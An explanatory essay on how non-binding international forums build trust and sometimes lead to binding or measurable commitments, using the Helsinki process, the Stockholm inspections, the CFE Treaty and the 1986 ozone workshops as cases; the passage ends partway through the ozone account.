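# How Non-Binding International Forums Build Trust and Lead to Binding or Measurable Commitments

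## What a non-binding forum is and how its promises can become binding

Governments can cooperate by negotiating a treaty, which creates duties under international law, or by meeting in an informal forum, where they may agree on a text that creates no legal duty. An informal forum is not based on a treaty and cannot oblige its members to act. It may meet once or every year, and it may include companies as well as states. The Group of Seven (G7), the yearly gathering of leading industrial democracies, is one example. Another is the Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors agree on how much capital banks should hold, and which states that its conclusions have no legal force. Such forums have become more attractive as treaties have become harder to conclude. According to Guruparan (2021), in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, a multilateral treaty usually takes decades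 to agree.

An informal forum normally produces non-binding commitments, also called political commitments, which are promises that a state or firm makes in public and that no court can enforce. Lawyers classify many of these commitments as soft law, a loose term for written rules and standards that guide conduct without binding anyone. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, called informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. A binding commitment is an obligation in a treaty, statute or regulation, with legal consequences for breach. Non-binding commitments sometimes become law through a treaty or domestic statute, a process scholars call hardening. Many never do, but some of those still change what governments and companies do.

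### Whether a promise binds and whether anyone can check it

A measurable commitment specifies who will do what by when, so that an outsider can tell whether it happened. It may or may not be legally binding.

Suppose frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, promise at a summit to test their models before release. This promise can take at least four forms (the wording is invented).

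| Form | Wording | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Vague pledge | "We will test our models before release." | Critics, who will struggle to show that there was one |
| Dated, checkable pledge | "From 1 January 2028 each signatory company will give an outside laboratory 30 days with every new flagship model, and will publish the laboratory's report on the day of release." | Anyone who looks for the report, but no court |
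| Regulation | "No company may sell such a model in this country until the regulator has held the laboratory's report for 30 days. The fine for breach is up to 5% of yearly revenue." | The regulator and the courts of that country |
| Treaty clause | "Each Party shall prohibit the sale of such models without that report, and shall notify the other Parties of every exemption it grants." | The other states, by whatever means the treaty gives them |

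Moving from the first form to the second doesn't change the company's legal position, but a journalist can now check the date to see whether the company kept its word. Only the regulation legally binds the company. The treaty clause binds states, which must then pass their own regulations. It reaches further than one state's regulation because every party is bound to the others by the same rule, and none can quietly repeal it.

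A text also does not have to take these steps in order. A treaty could oblige each party "to endeavour, as appropriate, to encourage the testing of advanced models". That sentence would be legally binding but would give an outsider almost nothing to check, far less than the dated pledge.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) makes the distinction exact by rating international arrangements on three features. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the parties, so that their conduct is subject to the general rules and procedures of international law. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that the parties have given third parties authority to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and perhaps to make further rules. Each feature is a matter of degree and can vary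 independently of the others. Simplified to high and low, the paper's ratings of some familiar arrangements are as follows.

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
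| Agenda 21, the environment programme of the 1992 Rio conference | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

The Vienna Convention is a treaty and the Helsinki Final Act is expressly not one, but the Final Act is the more precise of the two. The two-value coding is crude. Abbott and colleagues call the Final Act only "moderately precise" in their text, and they ask readers to treat the table as indicative. They also deliberately leave results out of the definition. A non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty, and whether states obey either is an empirical question. The scheme does not cover whether a promise can be checked. A precise promise about something secret, such as the contents of a laboratory, cannot be checked until somebody gains access, so a measurable commitment needs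 both precise wording and a way to observe what was promised.

Lawyers disagree about whether bindingness comes in degrees. Pauwelyn (2010), in *Informal International Public Policy Making*, contrasts a "bright line" school, for which a text is either law or not, with a "grey zone" school, for which instruments carry varying amounts of legal force. On either view, a document's title settles very little. In a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice applied a joint press communiqué as an agreement between Argentina and Uruguay, although it was not a formal treaty and the ministers had not formally signed it. The parties' intent counts for more than the title, so diplomats who want a text to stay non-binding usually say so in it. The bright line is more convenient for comparing forums because it treats a breach as either having legal consequences or not,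 and differences in precision and scrutiny can capture the gradations between commitments.

### Why governments choose informality

States' use of non-binding agreements seems odd at first. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) compare it to two sophisticated firms negotiating an important deal at length, signing written terms, and adding that no court may enforce them. Firms do this with letters of intent, but seldom with the final contract. States do it routinely, even on matters of great importance to them, although international law is already weakly enforced and a treaty is the most credible promise they can make.

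Lipson argues that the weakness of informal agreements is useful. Governments can make them quickly and quietly, avoid the political obstacles of ratification (the domestic approval that a treaty usually needs), and change or drop them later. They also don't have to formally and visibly pledge their national reputation. Informal agreements can cover major issues, as when the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis.

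The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) shows this flexibility. President Carter signed it in 1979 but did not pursue ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. President Reagan disliked the treaty and did not want to ratify it, but said in 1982 that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Both sides followed its rules on that basis for several years. By 1985, Reagan was accusing Moscow of testing a missile that the treaty prohibited and reserving the right to respond proportionately. No legal mechanism enforced the arrangement, and its terms loosened as soon as one side doubted the other's compliance.

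Guzman and Meyer argue that avoiding ratification is a weaker reason to choose a non-binding agreement than it appears. Authoritarian governments rarely face a legislature that can refuse them, and in a Westminster system the government controls parliament. Even an American president can choose among a treaty that needs two-thirds of the Senate, an agreement that needs simple majorities in both houses, and an executive agreement that needs no vote. Non-binding texts still save some effort, because lower-ranking specialists can conclude them without taking them through every interested ministry. Competition authorities often sign non-binding memoranda with each other.

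They also reject the idea that cautious states like soft law because it lowers their risk, since it loosens other states' promises as well as their own.

One of their own four explanations starts from the losses that a breach causes. When a firm breaks a contract, damages move money from one party to the other, so the payment causes the pair no overall loss. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, but the other state does not gain what the offender loses. Harsher penalties therefore deter more breaches but cause a larger joint loss when a breach happens anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a breach destroys 5 units of joint benefit, that the offender loses a further 10 under a treaty and 4 under an informal text, and that the treaty reduces the chance of breach from 30% to 20%. The informal text has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 and the treaty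 one of 0.2 × 15 = 3, so the informal text is better for the pair. If the treaty reduced the chance to 10%, its expected loss would be 1.5 and the treaty would be better. The choice depends on how much a treaty would increase compliance.

States may also prefer a non-binding text when they doubt that today's rule will suit future circumstances. One state can then depart from the text and lead the others to follow, which may be quicker than formal renegotiation. Vabulas (2011) argues that when states are unsure what others want, a standing informal body gives them a low-risk place to find a solution that formal institutions can then carry out. Such a body can also replace a formal organisation when members want speed, ambiguity or weak enforcement.

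Form also trades against content. Kal Raustiala, a law professor who asked in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) why states make some commitments binding and others not, expects domestic campaigners to press for binding texts, because they think that such texts work better and because a public treaty process gives them a way in. But on his view, which Guzman and Meyer share, a state that gives up legal force should be able to extract more demanding substance in return. A modest treaty and an ambitious declaration may be the real alternatives on the table. (The same informality lets officials settle matters out of sight of their parliaments, an objection that belongs with the question of accountability.)

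### When talk is enough

If the text obliges nobody, it can have an effect only through what the parties expect of each other. Trust here means being willing to rely on another party that could do harm by breaking its word. A small game shows when meetings can create enough trust.

Two rivals each choose to restrain themselves or to race. If both restrain themselves, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one restrains itself, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Let p be the probability that one side assigns to the other's restraint. That side gets an average of 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

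If each side thinks the probability p that the other will show restraint is one half, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. If a summit raises p to 0.8, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both stop racing. This happens without a new law, because each side now thinks the other is more likely to show restraint.

Promises build trust less easily than the arithmetic suggests. A government that plans to race also gains if its rival restrains (3 instead of 2), so it too will promise restraint, and the promise alone doesn't show which governments are sincere. This is why negotiators value small tests of good faith. A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information or access, such as advance notice of military manoeuvres, that serves to show that no attack is coming. Suppose a government that means to restrain always admits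 observers, while one that means to race does so only half the time. Starting from even odds, one visit raises the probability of good faith to 2/3, just at the threshold, and a second visit that is equally hard to fake raises it to 4/5. A test that a government planning to race would always pass would leave the odds unchanged. Repeated contact also helps because it creates more occasions on which a bad-faith partner might slip. Results from experiments in which people talk or make pledges before playing similar games are relevant to the comparison between forums.

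If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This exceeds the 4p from restraint by 2 − p, which is positive whatever p is. Even a government that is certain its rival will hold back does better by 1 if it races. Neither talk nor trust is enough here, because the trusted government still has a reason to cheat.

A penalty can still deter racing. If a racer is caught with probability d and then loses F, racing is no longer worthwhile once d × F reaches 2 − p. Trust can halve the required product, from 2 when p is 0 to 1 when p is 1, but cannot bring it to zero. When p is 1, a one-in-four chance of detection requires a penalty of 4, while a four-in-five chance requires only 1.25.

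In this formula, legal force mostly raises the penalty, F, and measurability mostly raises the chance of detection, d. Guzman and Meyer hold that breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation more than breaking an informal accord, but they note that reputation deters too little partly because outsiders often cannot see who broke the deal. A treaty with a penalty of 5 and a one-in-ten chance of detection gives a product of 0.5. A pledge with a penalty of 1.5 and an eight-in-ten chance gives 1.2, which is enough when trust is complete.

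When rivals deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can enforce a promise without a court. Suppose they meet again with probability r after each round, and one act of racing ends restraint on both sides for good. A side that cheats gets 5 once and then 2 in each later round, instead of 4 in every round. Cheating brings no gain if r is at least 1/3, provided each side can see what the other did. The Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909 between the United States and Canada has lasted because each country knows that its own breach would trigger the other's. Retaliation is a weaker deterrent in agreements with many parties. If one small country breaks a large environmental agreement, the others are unlikely to start polluting in response.

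Shared diagnosis, meaning an agreed account of the problem, its seriousness and its causes, matters because governments seldom know which of the two games they are in. If scientists from both sides persuade their governments that an unchecked race would endanger the winner too, the believed payoff to racing alone may fall from 5 to 3, turning a game in which talk is useless into one in which it can succeed. Both governments must be sincerely persuaded, though, and a state that cannot see its partner's payoffs may want a treaty in case the partner still values racing alone at 5.

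### Routes to binding force

A non-binding promise becomes binding most directly through a later treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was an aspirational text with weak institutions, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights later turned much of it into binding obligations, with modest institutions of its own. Non-binding texts can also follow treaties. According to de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons (1999) in *Commitment and Compliance*, the legal scholar Dinah Shelton, who directed a three-year study of soft law for the American Society of International Law, found that non-binding texts tended to precede treaties on human rights but usually followed treaties on the environment, filling in what those treaties had left vague. Similarly, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes a binding but loose duty to control exports, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's non-binding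 guidelines specify what that duty involves.

Domestic law is often quicker, since one parliament can act alone. In 2011 the United Nations adopted guiding principles on business and human rights, which set out how companies should look for and prevent abuses connected with their operations. The drafters chose a non-binding standard partly to include as many states and businesses as possible. France wrote some of these principles into law in 2017, and Germany followed with a supply chain statute in 2021. Guruparan attributes the move to legislation to many companies' slow response and to revulsion at reports of serious abuses. If that is right, legislators enacted a standard the forum had already worked out because voluntary compliance had failed.

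Market pressure can make a promise costly to break without legislation. An insurer may charge more to a company that has no test report, or a large customer may require the report in its purchase contract, which makes the pledge an enforceable duty between two private parties. This pressure does not always lead to public law. Businesses can also use company codes, such as the Sullivan Principles for firms operating in South Africa under apartheid, to pre-empt regulation.

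Conditions on money or access work in a similar way, but governments and lenders control them. A development bank can limit its loans to states that meet a standard, and a regulator can close its market to foreign firms that do not. Shelton's study lists financial incentives among the factors that improve compliance. Controlling access also lets officials inspect those who seek it. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, 27 maritime authorities harmonise their inspections of visiting ships. The memorandum is soft law, but the inspections make it more likely that shipowners who break the binding conventions on safety and pollution will be caught.

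### The problem of cause

Even if most members of a forum pass a law they promised there within a few years of the meeting, the forum may have had little to do with it. States join forums whose aims they already share and sign texts they expect to be able to honour. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, observes that governments enter agreements cautiously and often negotiate treaties that essentially preserve the status quo.

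Compliance is conduct that matches a rule. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (2014), an essay in the *American Journal of International Law*'s online companion, calls law effective only if it has changed a state's behaviour. If ten states pledge to pass a testing law that eight would have passed anyway, and nine have it two years later, compliance is 90% but the pledge has changed only one state's behaviour. Compliance can also understate effectiveness, as the essay's title implies. A government that promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by 30% has broken its promise, but it may still have cut them far more than it would have without one.

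The same difficulty affects research on what makes soft law work. Shelton's project found that specific obligations worked better than vague ones and that monitoring and follow-up were crucial. But it covered only instruments whose makers intended a genuine effort to comply, and few of these were unconnected to binding law. Precise wording may therefore have caused compliance, or states that were going to comply anyway may have found it easy to agree on. The case studies cannot fully separate these explanations.

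The evidence that a forum led to a binding commitment is stronger if a state departed from its earlier position after the meeting, if members changed policy while similar non-members did not, or if officials used the forum's own wording or deadline when they drafted the law. A forum can also matter when states already agree, because they may still need a place to settle on one version of what they want and to learn that the others are serious about it.

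Four questions apply to each case, from the Helsinki process of the 1970s to the AI agreements of 2026. Who took part, and did they include the states or firms whose conduct had to change? How precise was the text? What follow-up was there, meaning a dated later meeting, report or review in which somebody examined the earlier promises? The most demanding common form of follow-up is peer review, in which members examine each other's conduct against an agreed standard. What else could explain the result, such as a scandal, a new technology, a change of government or a decision the members had already made?

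## The Helsinki process: from voluntary military notifications to an arms treaty

Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975, after two years of negotiation in Helsinki and Geneva. They were the members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and the neutral and non-aligned countries of Europe. Albania did not take part. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), where they negotiated, worked by consensus. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore each block any sentence, and every military promise in the Final Act had the consent of the governments whose armies it concerned.

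The signatories of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975) deliberately avoided making it a treaty. In its closing paragraphs, they declared the text ineligible for registration under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, under which member states register treaties. They also promised to publish the text at home and make it known as widely as possible, which later proved important.

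Negotiators sorted the subjects into three "baskets". Basket I covered security, with ten principles for relations between states and a few military measures. Basket II covered trade, science and the environment. Basket III covered human contacts, information, culture and education, including practical questions such as whether a divided family could reunite or a Western newspaper could be sold in Prague.

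The baskets made a bargain possible. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and the signatories declared one another's frontiers inviolable. Western governments obtained a principle on human rights and the humanitarian promises of Basket III. Another principle ruled out intervention in other states' internal affairs, which gave Moscow an obvious reply to any complaint about human rights. But French diplomats had worked to give the principles equal status, and the signatories agreed to apply all ten "equally and unreservedly".

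Expectations were low. *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process* (Pap, 2025) recounts that US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said the Soviets could write Basket III "in Swahili" for all the difference it would make. American conservatives accused President Ford of legitimising Soviet domination of Eastern Europe, and dissidents there at first saw the conference as a capitulation.

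The signatories also agreed to meet again in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how each had carried out the Final Act and to arrange further meetings. The Belgrade meeting ran from October 1977 to March 1978, according to a chronology by the US National Defense University. Meetings in Madrid (1980–1983) and Vienna (1986–1989) followed. At each meeting, governments could criticise one another's records and commission new negotiations.

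### The promise to announce manoeuvres

Large exercises worried European governments because an army could use one as cover for a surprise attack. The Final Act included measures to address that fear. A briefing paper held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library credits the smaller European countries with pressing for them. Under these voluntary measures, each state would notify all the others of any major manoeuvre involving more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days before it began, giving its purpose, area, dates and numbers. States would also invite observers "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis".

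The wording was precise enough for an outsider to spot a breach, but it left wide gaps. A government could hold an exercise with 24,000 troops without notice, and the Soviet Union could do the same with 60,000 if it kept them more than 250 kilometres from its European borders. Any state could also move large forces unannounced, because the signatories had left the notification of "movements", as opposed to manoeuvres, to each government's discretion.

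Neither side seems to have broken the promise in its first months. By October 1975 the Warsaw Pact countries had announced no manoeuvres, but a British minister told Parliament that none they had held was known to have exceeded 25,000 troops (Hansard, 1975). An internal NATO report also found no evidence of evasion, though it noted that the Warsaw Pact countries had ignored invitations to Allied manoeuvres (NATO, 1975). By January 1976 NATO members had announced seven exercises (Hansard, 1976).

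American officials were meanwhile looking for a way around the rule. Every year the United States practised reinforcing West Germany in an exercise called Reforger. Declassified cables described by Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, show that State and Defense Department advisers thought they could avoid notifying it by calling it a "movement". Unredacted infers that the United States probably did not announce its 1983 exercises either, when it flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe in radio silence and Soviet commanders feared a real attack. This remains a guess because the cables for that year were still secret. It partly conflicts with a British minister's statement, in Hansard's *NATO Exercises*, that NATO members notified all manoeuvres above the threshold, unless the allies did not count the airlift as a manoeuvre.

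Soviet officials accepted the measures grudgingly but treated them quite positively at first, according to a State Department paper reproduced by Unredacted. Relations then worsened with the invasion of Afghanistan, the quarrel over new missiles in Europe and martial law in Poland. In September 1981 the Soviet Union held a large exercise, Zapad 81 ("West"). NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981) records a dispute over whether the Soviet notification was complete. By July 1984 the Warsaw Pact had not invited NATO observers to a major manoeuvre for five years, according to Hansard (1984).

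The fullest count comes from an OSCE article by Wolfgang Richter, a retired colonel who advised Germany's mission to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the CSCE's successor. Between 1975 and 1986, states announced 72 large manoeuvres, and observers attended 47 of them. States also announced 53 smaller exercises that they had no duty to report, and observers attended 19 of those. Richter calls this limited and selective implementation. The figures do not give a compliance rate, because they omit any large manoeuvre that a government did not announce, and other states had no right to inspect suspected ones.

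### Stockholm adds a right to inspect

Governments agreed on no new military measures in Belgrade or Madrid. In Madrid, however, they agreed to hold a separate conference on the subject, in Stockholm from January 1984, and set its terms in advance. Any new measures had to be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and cover the whole of Europe, including Soviet territory as far as the Urals.

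NATO members presented their proposals at the start. The Soviet side preferred declarations, such as a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Progress was slow until the late summer of 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept inspections on its soil. The conference adopted its text on 19 September. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) changed the 1975 rules as follows.

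| Rule | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvres to announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Troop transfers and concentrations | Optional | Same thresholds as manoeuvres |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Observers | Voluntary invitations | Compulsory invitations from 17,000 troops |
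| Yearly calendar of exercises | None | Due each 15 November for the next year |
| Limits on exercises | None | Above 40,000 troops, only if in the calendar; above 75,000, only if announced two calendar years before |
| Inspection | None | On request, without right of refusal |
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding |

A state that doubted another's compliance could request an inspection by naming an area and giving its reasons. The other state had 24 hours to reply and could not refuse or delay by disputing the reasons. Within 36 hours of the request, up to four inspectors could enter the country. They had 48 hours to survey the area from the ground, the air or both, and then sent a report to all 35 states. A country did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state, and could keep sensitive sites closed.

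The limits on size were also new. A government that wanted to gather 80,000 troops for an exercise in March 1990 had to announce it by 15 November 1988. If it gathered them without that notice, it broke its commitment, whatever explanation it gave, so other governments had a warning sign that did not require them to guess its intentions.

Robert Barry, who led the American delegation, described the gains and losses at a congressional hearing, published as the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986). Most of the measures NATO proposed in 1984 were included in the text, which Barry attributed to allied unity. The West did not get inspection flights in neutral countries' aircraft, or as much exchange of information as it wanted. The Soviet Union got a declaration against the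 use of force, but Western delegates made it apply between allies too, to counter Moscow's claimed right to intervene in other socialist countries.

Washington agreed to give notice of planned troop movements by air from the United States to Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). This concession closed the gap that US officials had tried to use a decade earlier. Western negotiators also accepted a higher notification threshold than they thought best because, as one of them put it, too much had been achieved to fail over a couple of thousand men.

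The Stockholm measures, which took effect on 1 January 1987, still created no treaty obligation, but they made breaches more likely to be caught. Richter reports that the first mutual observations that year confirmed compliance and that professional contacts between officers helped build trust.

### How much the forum had to do with the treaty

In Paris on 19 November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which set legal limits on the forces themselves. The signatories were the members of the two alliances. The neutral countries, which had helped negotiate the earlier measures, were not parties. The treaty capped each alliance's equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals at the same level, to be reached within 40 months of entry into force (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1993).

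| Equipment | Ceiling for each alliance | Ceiling for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 13,600 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The treaty's verification rules went well beyond those agreed in Stockholm. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) lists routine and challenge inspections, on-site monitoring of weapons destruction, and a joint consultative group to settle disputes. The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union both broke up in 1991. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2023) reports that in May 1992 the Soviet successor states signed an agreement in Tashkent dividing the Soviet quota among themselves. The treaty still entered into force that November, and about three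 years later the parties had eliminated some 50,000 weapons, according to the encyclopedia article *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*. In the 1999 revision published by the OSCE, they noted that they had met the treaty's overall ceilings.

Much of the movement from voluntary notices in 1975 to inspections in 1986 and legal ceilings in 1990 came after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, so it may not have been the work of one process. The Warsaw Pact announced a defensive military doctrine in May 1987. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty outside the CSCE that abolished their intermediate-range missiles and included its own inspections. A year later Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would demobilise 500,000 troops and withdraw 50,000 from Eastern Europe without waiting for a deal, as doc.surf's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces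 in Europe* recounts. Formal CFE talks began only in March 1989.

The best comparison is with the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction talks, which the two alliances opened in 1973 to negotiate force cuts in Central Europe. Many of the same governments took part and aimed at binding limits from the start, but the talks made no progress for over a decade, while Soviet policy remained unchanged. According to a NATO paper, the alliance's members deliberately separated the CSCE's confidence-building measures from measures that limited forces, a distinction the Warsaw Pact never accepted. The Helsinki measures were therefore not designed as a first step towards the CFE Treaty.

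Still, the change of leader does not explain everything. In 1983, two years before Gorbachev took power, the Soviet Union accepted the Madrid terms, which included verification and extended coverage from the 250-kilometre strip of 1975 to the Urals. The CFE Treaty's area also runs to the Urals. The West had proposed the draft that became the Stockholm Document more than a year before Gorbachev took power. Barry expected the first trial of challenge inspection to help in designing the monitoring of arms treaties. The CFE parties recorded that they had negotiated within the CSCE's framework and said they wanted to eliminate the capability for surprise attack, which the 1975 notices had also been meant to guard against.

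On this evidence, Gorbachev's decisions explain why there was a treaty by 1990. The CSCE probably explains some of its contents and why governments could write it in about twenty months. Without a reforming Soviet leader, the CSCE states would most likely have gone on exchanging notices of military activities rather than agreeing to a treaty. Such a leader might well have reached a similar treaty without the CSCE, though perhaps later and with weaker inspections.

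### Citizens' groups and the human-rights clauses

The human-rights promises had no thresholds or inspectors, and citizens monitored compliance themselves. The signatory states had confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights" and had published the text. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to record Soviet violations, and the signatories of Charter 77 did similar work in Czechoslovakia.

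Thomas (2001) argued in *The Helsinki Effect* that these groups gave the clauses their force. On his account, the Final Act changed the agenda of East–West relations and gave opposition movements a common platform, and so contributed directly to the end of communist rule. A government could dismiss foreign demands for free speech more easily than those of its own citizens quoting a text it had signed and printed. The review meetings also mattered, because at Belgrade the Carter administration began to publicly criticise individual cases that diplomats had previously raised in private.

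Later historians have mostly built on Thomas's work, but several of their findings, which Pap summarises, limit how much the norms could have achieved alone. Andrei Zagorski points out that citizens' groups never gained direct access to the CSCE and depended on Western governments to raise their cases. Douglas Selvage, using the files of Eastern security services, finds that the police had crushed organised dissent across most of the bloc by 1980–1982. The network survived because Western supporters kept lobbying and because communist governments needed Western trade, credit and arms agreements, which a general crackdown would have put at risk. Samuel Moyn places Helsinki within a wider turn to the language of human rights in the 1970s.

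Contemporary evidence fits the cautious version, because eleven years of exposure did not protect the monitors. NATO's 1981 report described continuing arrests of Moscow monitors but noted that Charter 77's spokesmen were still documenting violations. On 1 October 1986, less than two weeks after the Stockholm agreement, Senator Alfonse D'Amato welcomed the news of Orlov's release and added that 41 other monitors were still in prison.

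Oliver Bange connects this strand to the military one, arguing that Gorbachev's leadership traded human-rights concessions for progress on military measures, which the East German secret police regarded as a "sell-out". If so, the baskets worked as their designers had hoped, since a government that wanted something in one had to make concessions in another. The monitors kept the human-rights demands from being forgotten, but the exchange also required a Soviet leader who wanted arms control enough to make concessions on them.

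### The treaty's collapse

The CFE Treaty's ceilings assumed two blocs, but the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. The parties signed an adapted version in November 1999 at Russia's request, but NATO members would not ratify it while Russian forces remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine. NATO members suspended the treaty in response. The treaty's legal force made leaving slower and more visible but did not prevent it. Withdrawal could not undo the destruction of weapons in the 1990s.

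The non-binding measures developed separately. At Vienna in 1989 the participating states agreed to keep strengthening the Stockholm rules. This produced the Vienna Document of 1990, which they revised several times, most recently in 2011. A state can stop observing such a document without withdrawing from it. *Beyond Zapad 2017* (Litzenberger, 2017) describes a long pattern of Russian exercises arranged to avoid confidence-building commitments. The issue with that year's exercise was whether it reached 13,000 troops, the level at which a state must now invite observers. RUSI's *Zapad-2017* reported that a Russian admiral expected all his fleet's assets to take part, which would have added about 11,700 troops, compared with the 2,500 declared on Russian soil.

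The Vienna Document also lets a state demand an explanation of unusual military activity. Ukraine did so in February 2022, as Russian forces gathered on its borders. Russia did not answer, and it invaded within two weeks. By the time Russia and Belarus held the next Zapad exercise in September 2025, the European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (2025) had reported fears that Moscow would use the deployments as cover for a further offensive, and had called for military confidence-building measures.

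## The ozone workshops of 1986 and the Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted a treaty with numerical limits to protect the ozone layer one year after the second of two informal workshops at which participants made no commitments. By comparison, Europe's governments took fifteen years to move from the voluntary notices of Helsinki to an arms treaty.

Ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable, non-toxic chemicals that were used in spray cans, refrigerators, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronic parts. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, researchers in California, proposed that CFCs drift slowly upwards, break down under radiation and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps.

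### A deadlock and a date

In March 1985, governments brought together in Vienna by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which bound them to cooperate on the problem but set no limits on CFCs. They had also tried to agree on a protocol, a further treaty with controls, but failed because two groups wanted different controls. The Toronto Group, which included the United States, Canada and Nordic countries, proposed a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols. The European Community (EC) proposed a cap on CFC production capacity.

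Neither side was offering to give up much, since American firms were already subject to an aerosol ban and European plants had not yet reached the EC's cap. Richard Benedick, the State Department official who became the chief US negotiator, later summarized each bloc's position as "I've done this to protect the ozone layer, why don't you do the same?" UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) reproduces the remark.

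The governments did agree on how to continue. Under the resolution they passed, UNEP was to reopen negotiations, with 1987 as the target for a legally binding protocol, and to hold a workshop first "to develop a more common understanding of factors affecting the ozone layer". *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay, quotes this account from Benedick's earlier history of the negotiations, also titled *Ozone Diplomacy*. European industry opposed the resolution, but three EC members, Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands, helped to pass it.

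A negotiation was already planned to follow the workshops before anyone had written a paper for them. There was also some agreement about the problem. When officials met in London in September 1985 to plan the workshops, their British host said that nobody still questioned the need to control CFCs, only how to do it, according to a UNEP record of the meeting.

### Two workshops without promises

Experts from 23 countries met in Rome from 26 to 30 May 1986. UNEP's *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986) shows how little they agreed on. UNEP had sent more than 170 requests for data on CFCs and received 18 replies, so participants relied heavily on figures that manufacturers had reported to an American trade association.

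Participants then argued about how fast CFC production would grow. An American consultant, Michael Gibbs, proposed testing policies against three growth rates for the two main CFCs: 1.2%, 2.5% and 3.8% a year from 1985 to 2050. Those rates would multiply output by about 2, 5 and 11 by the end of the period. European manufacturers replied that such forecasts were seldom accurate for more than five years ahead, and British officials didn't want the numbers to be taken as a consensus. Participants settled on a range of 0 to 5%, which allows for anything from no growth to a 24-fold increase.

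The costs of control were no clearer. Two studies of American regulation had reached opposite conclusions from the same data, and one put the savings from switching to other propellants at $165 million. A manager from DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said that his company had spent significant sums on alternative compounds without success, and that alternatives would probably cost three to six times as much as existing CFCs. A spokesman for European manufacturers thought they would cost eight to ten times as much.

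The second workshop ran from 8 to 12 September in Leesburg, Virginia, with experts from 26 countries. The UNEP list of participants includes officials, atmospheric scientists, economists, and representatives of chemical companies, foam and frozen food makers, and four American environmental groups. Journalists could attend for the first three days. Some of the national experts were company employees. One of France's experts worked for Atochem, a CFC producer, and Italy's only listed participant worked for the chemical firm Montefluos.

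Benedick, who chaired the Leesburg workshop, told participants that they were there to exchange views, not to negotiate. Each topic had a country or organisation responsible for collecting papers. The Rome report had attributed most remarks to named speakers, but the Leesburg report attributed most to "several experts", which made it easier for participants to try out ideas without committing their governments.

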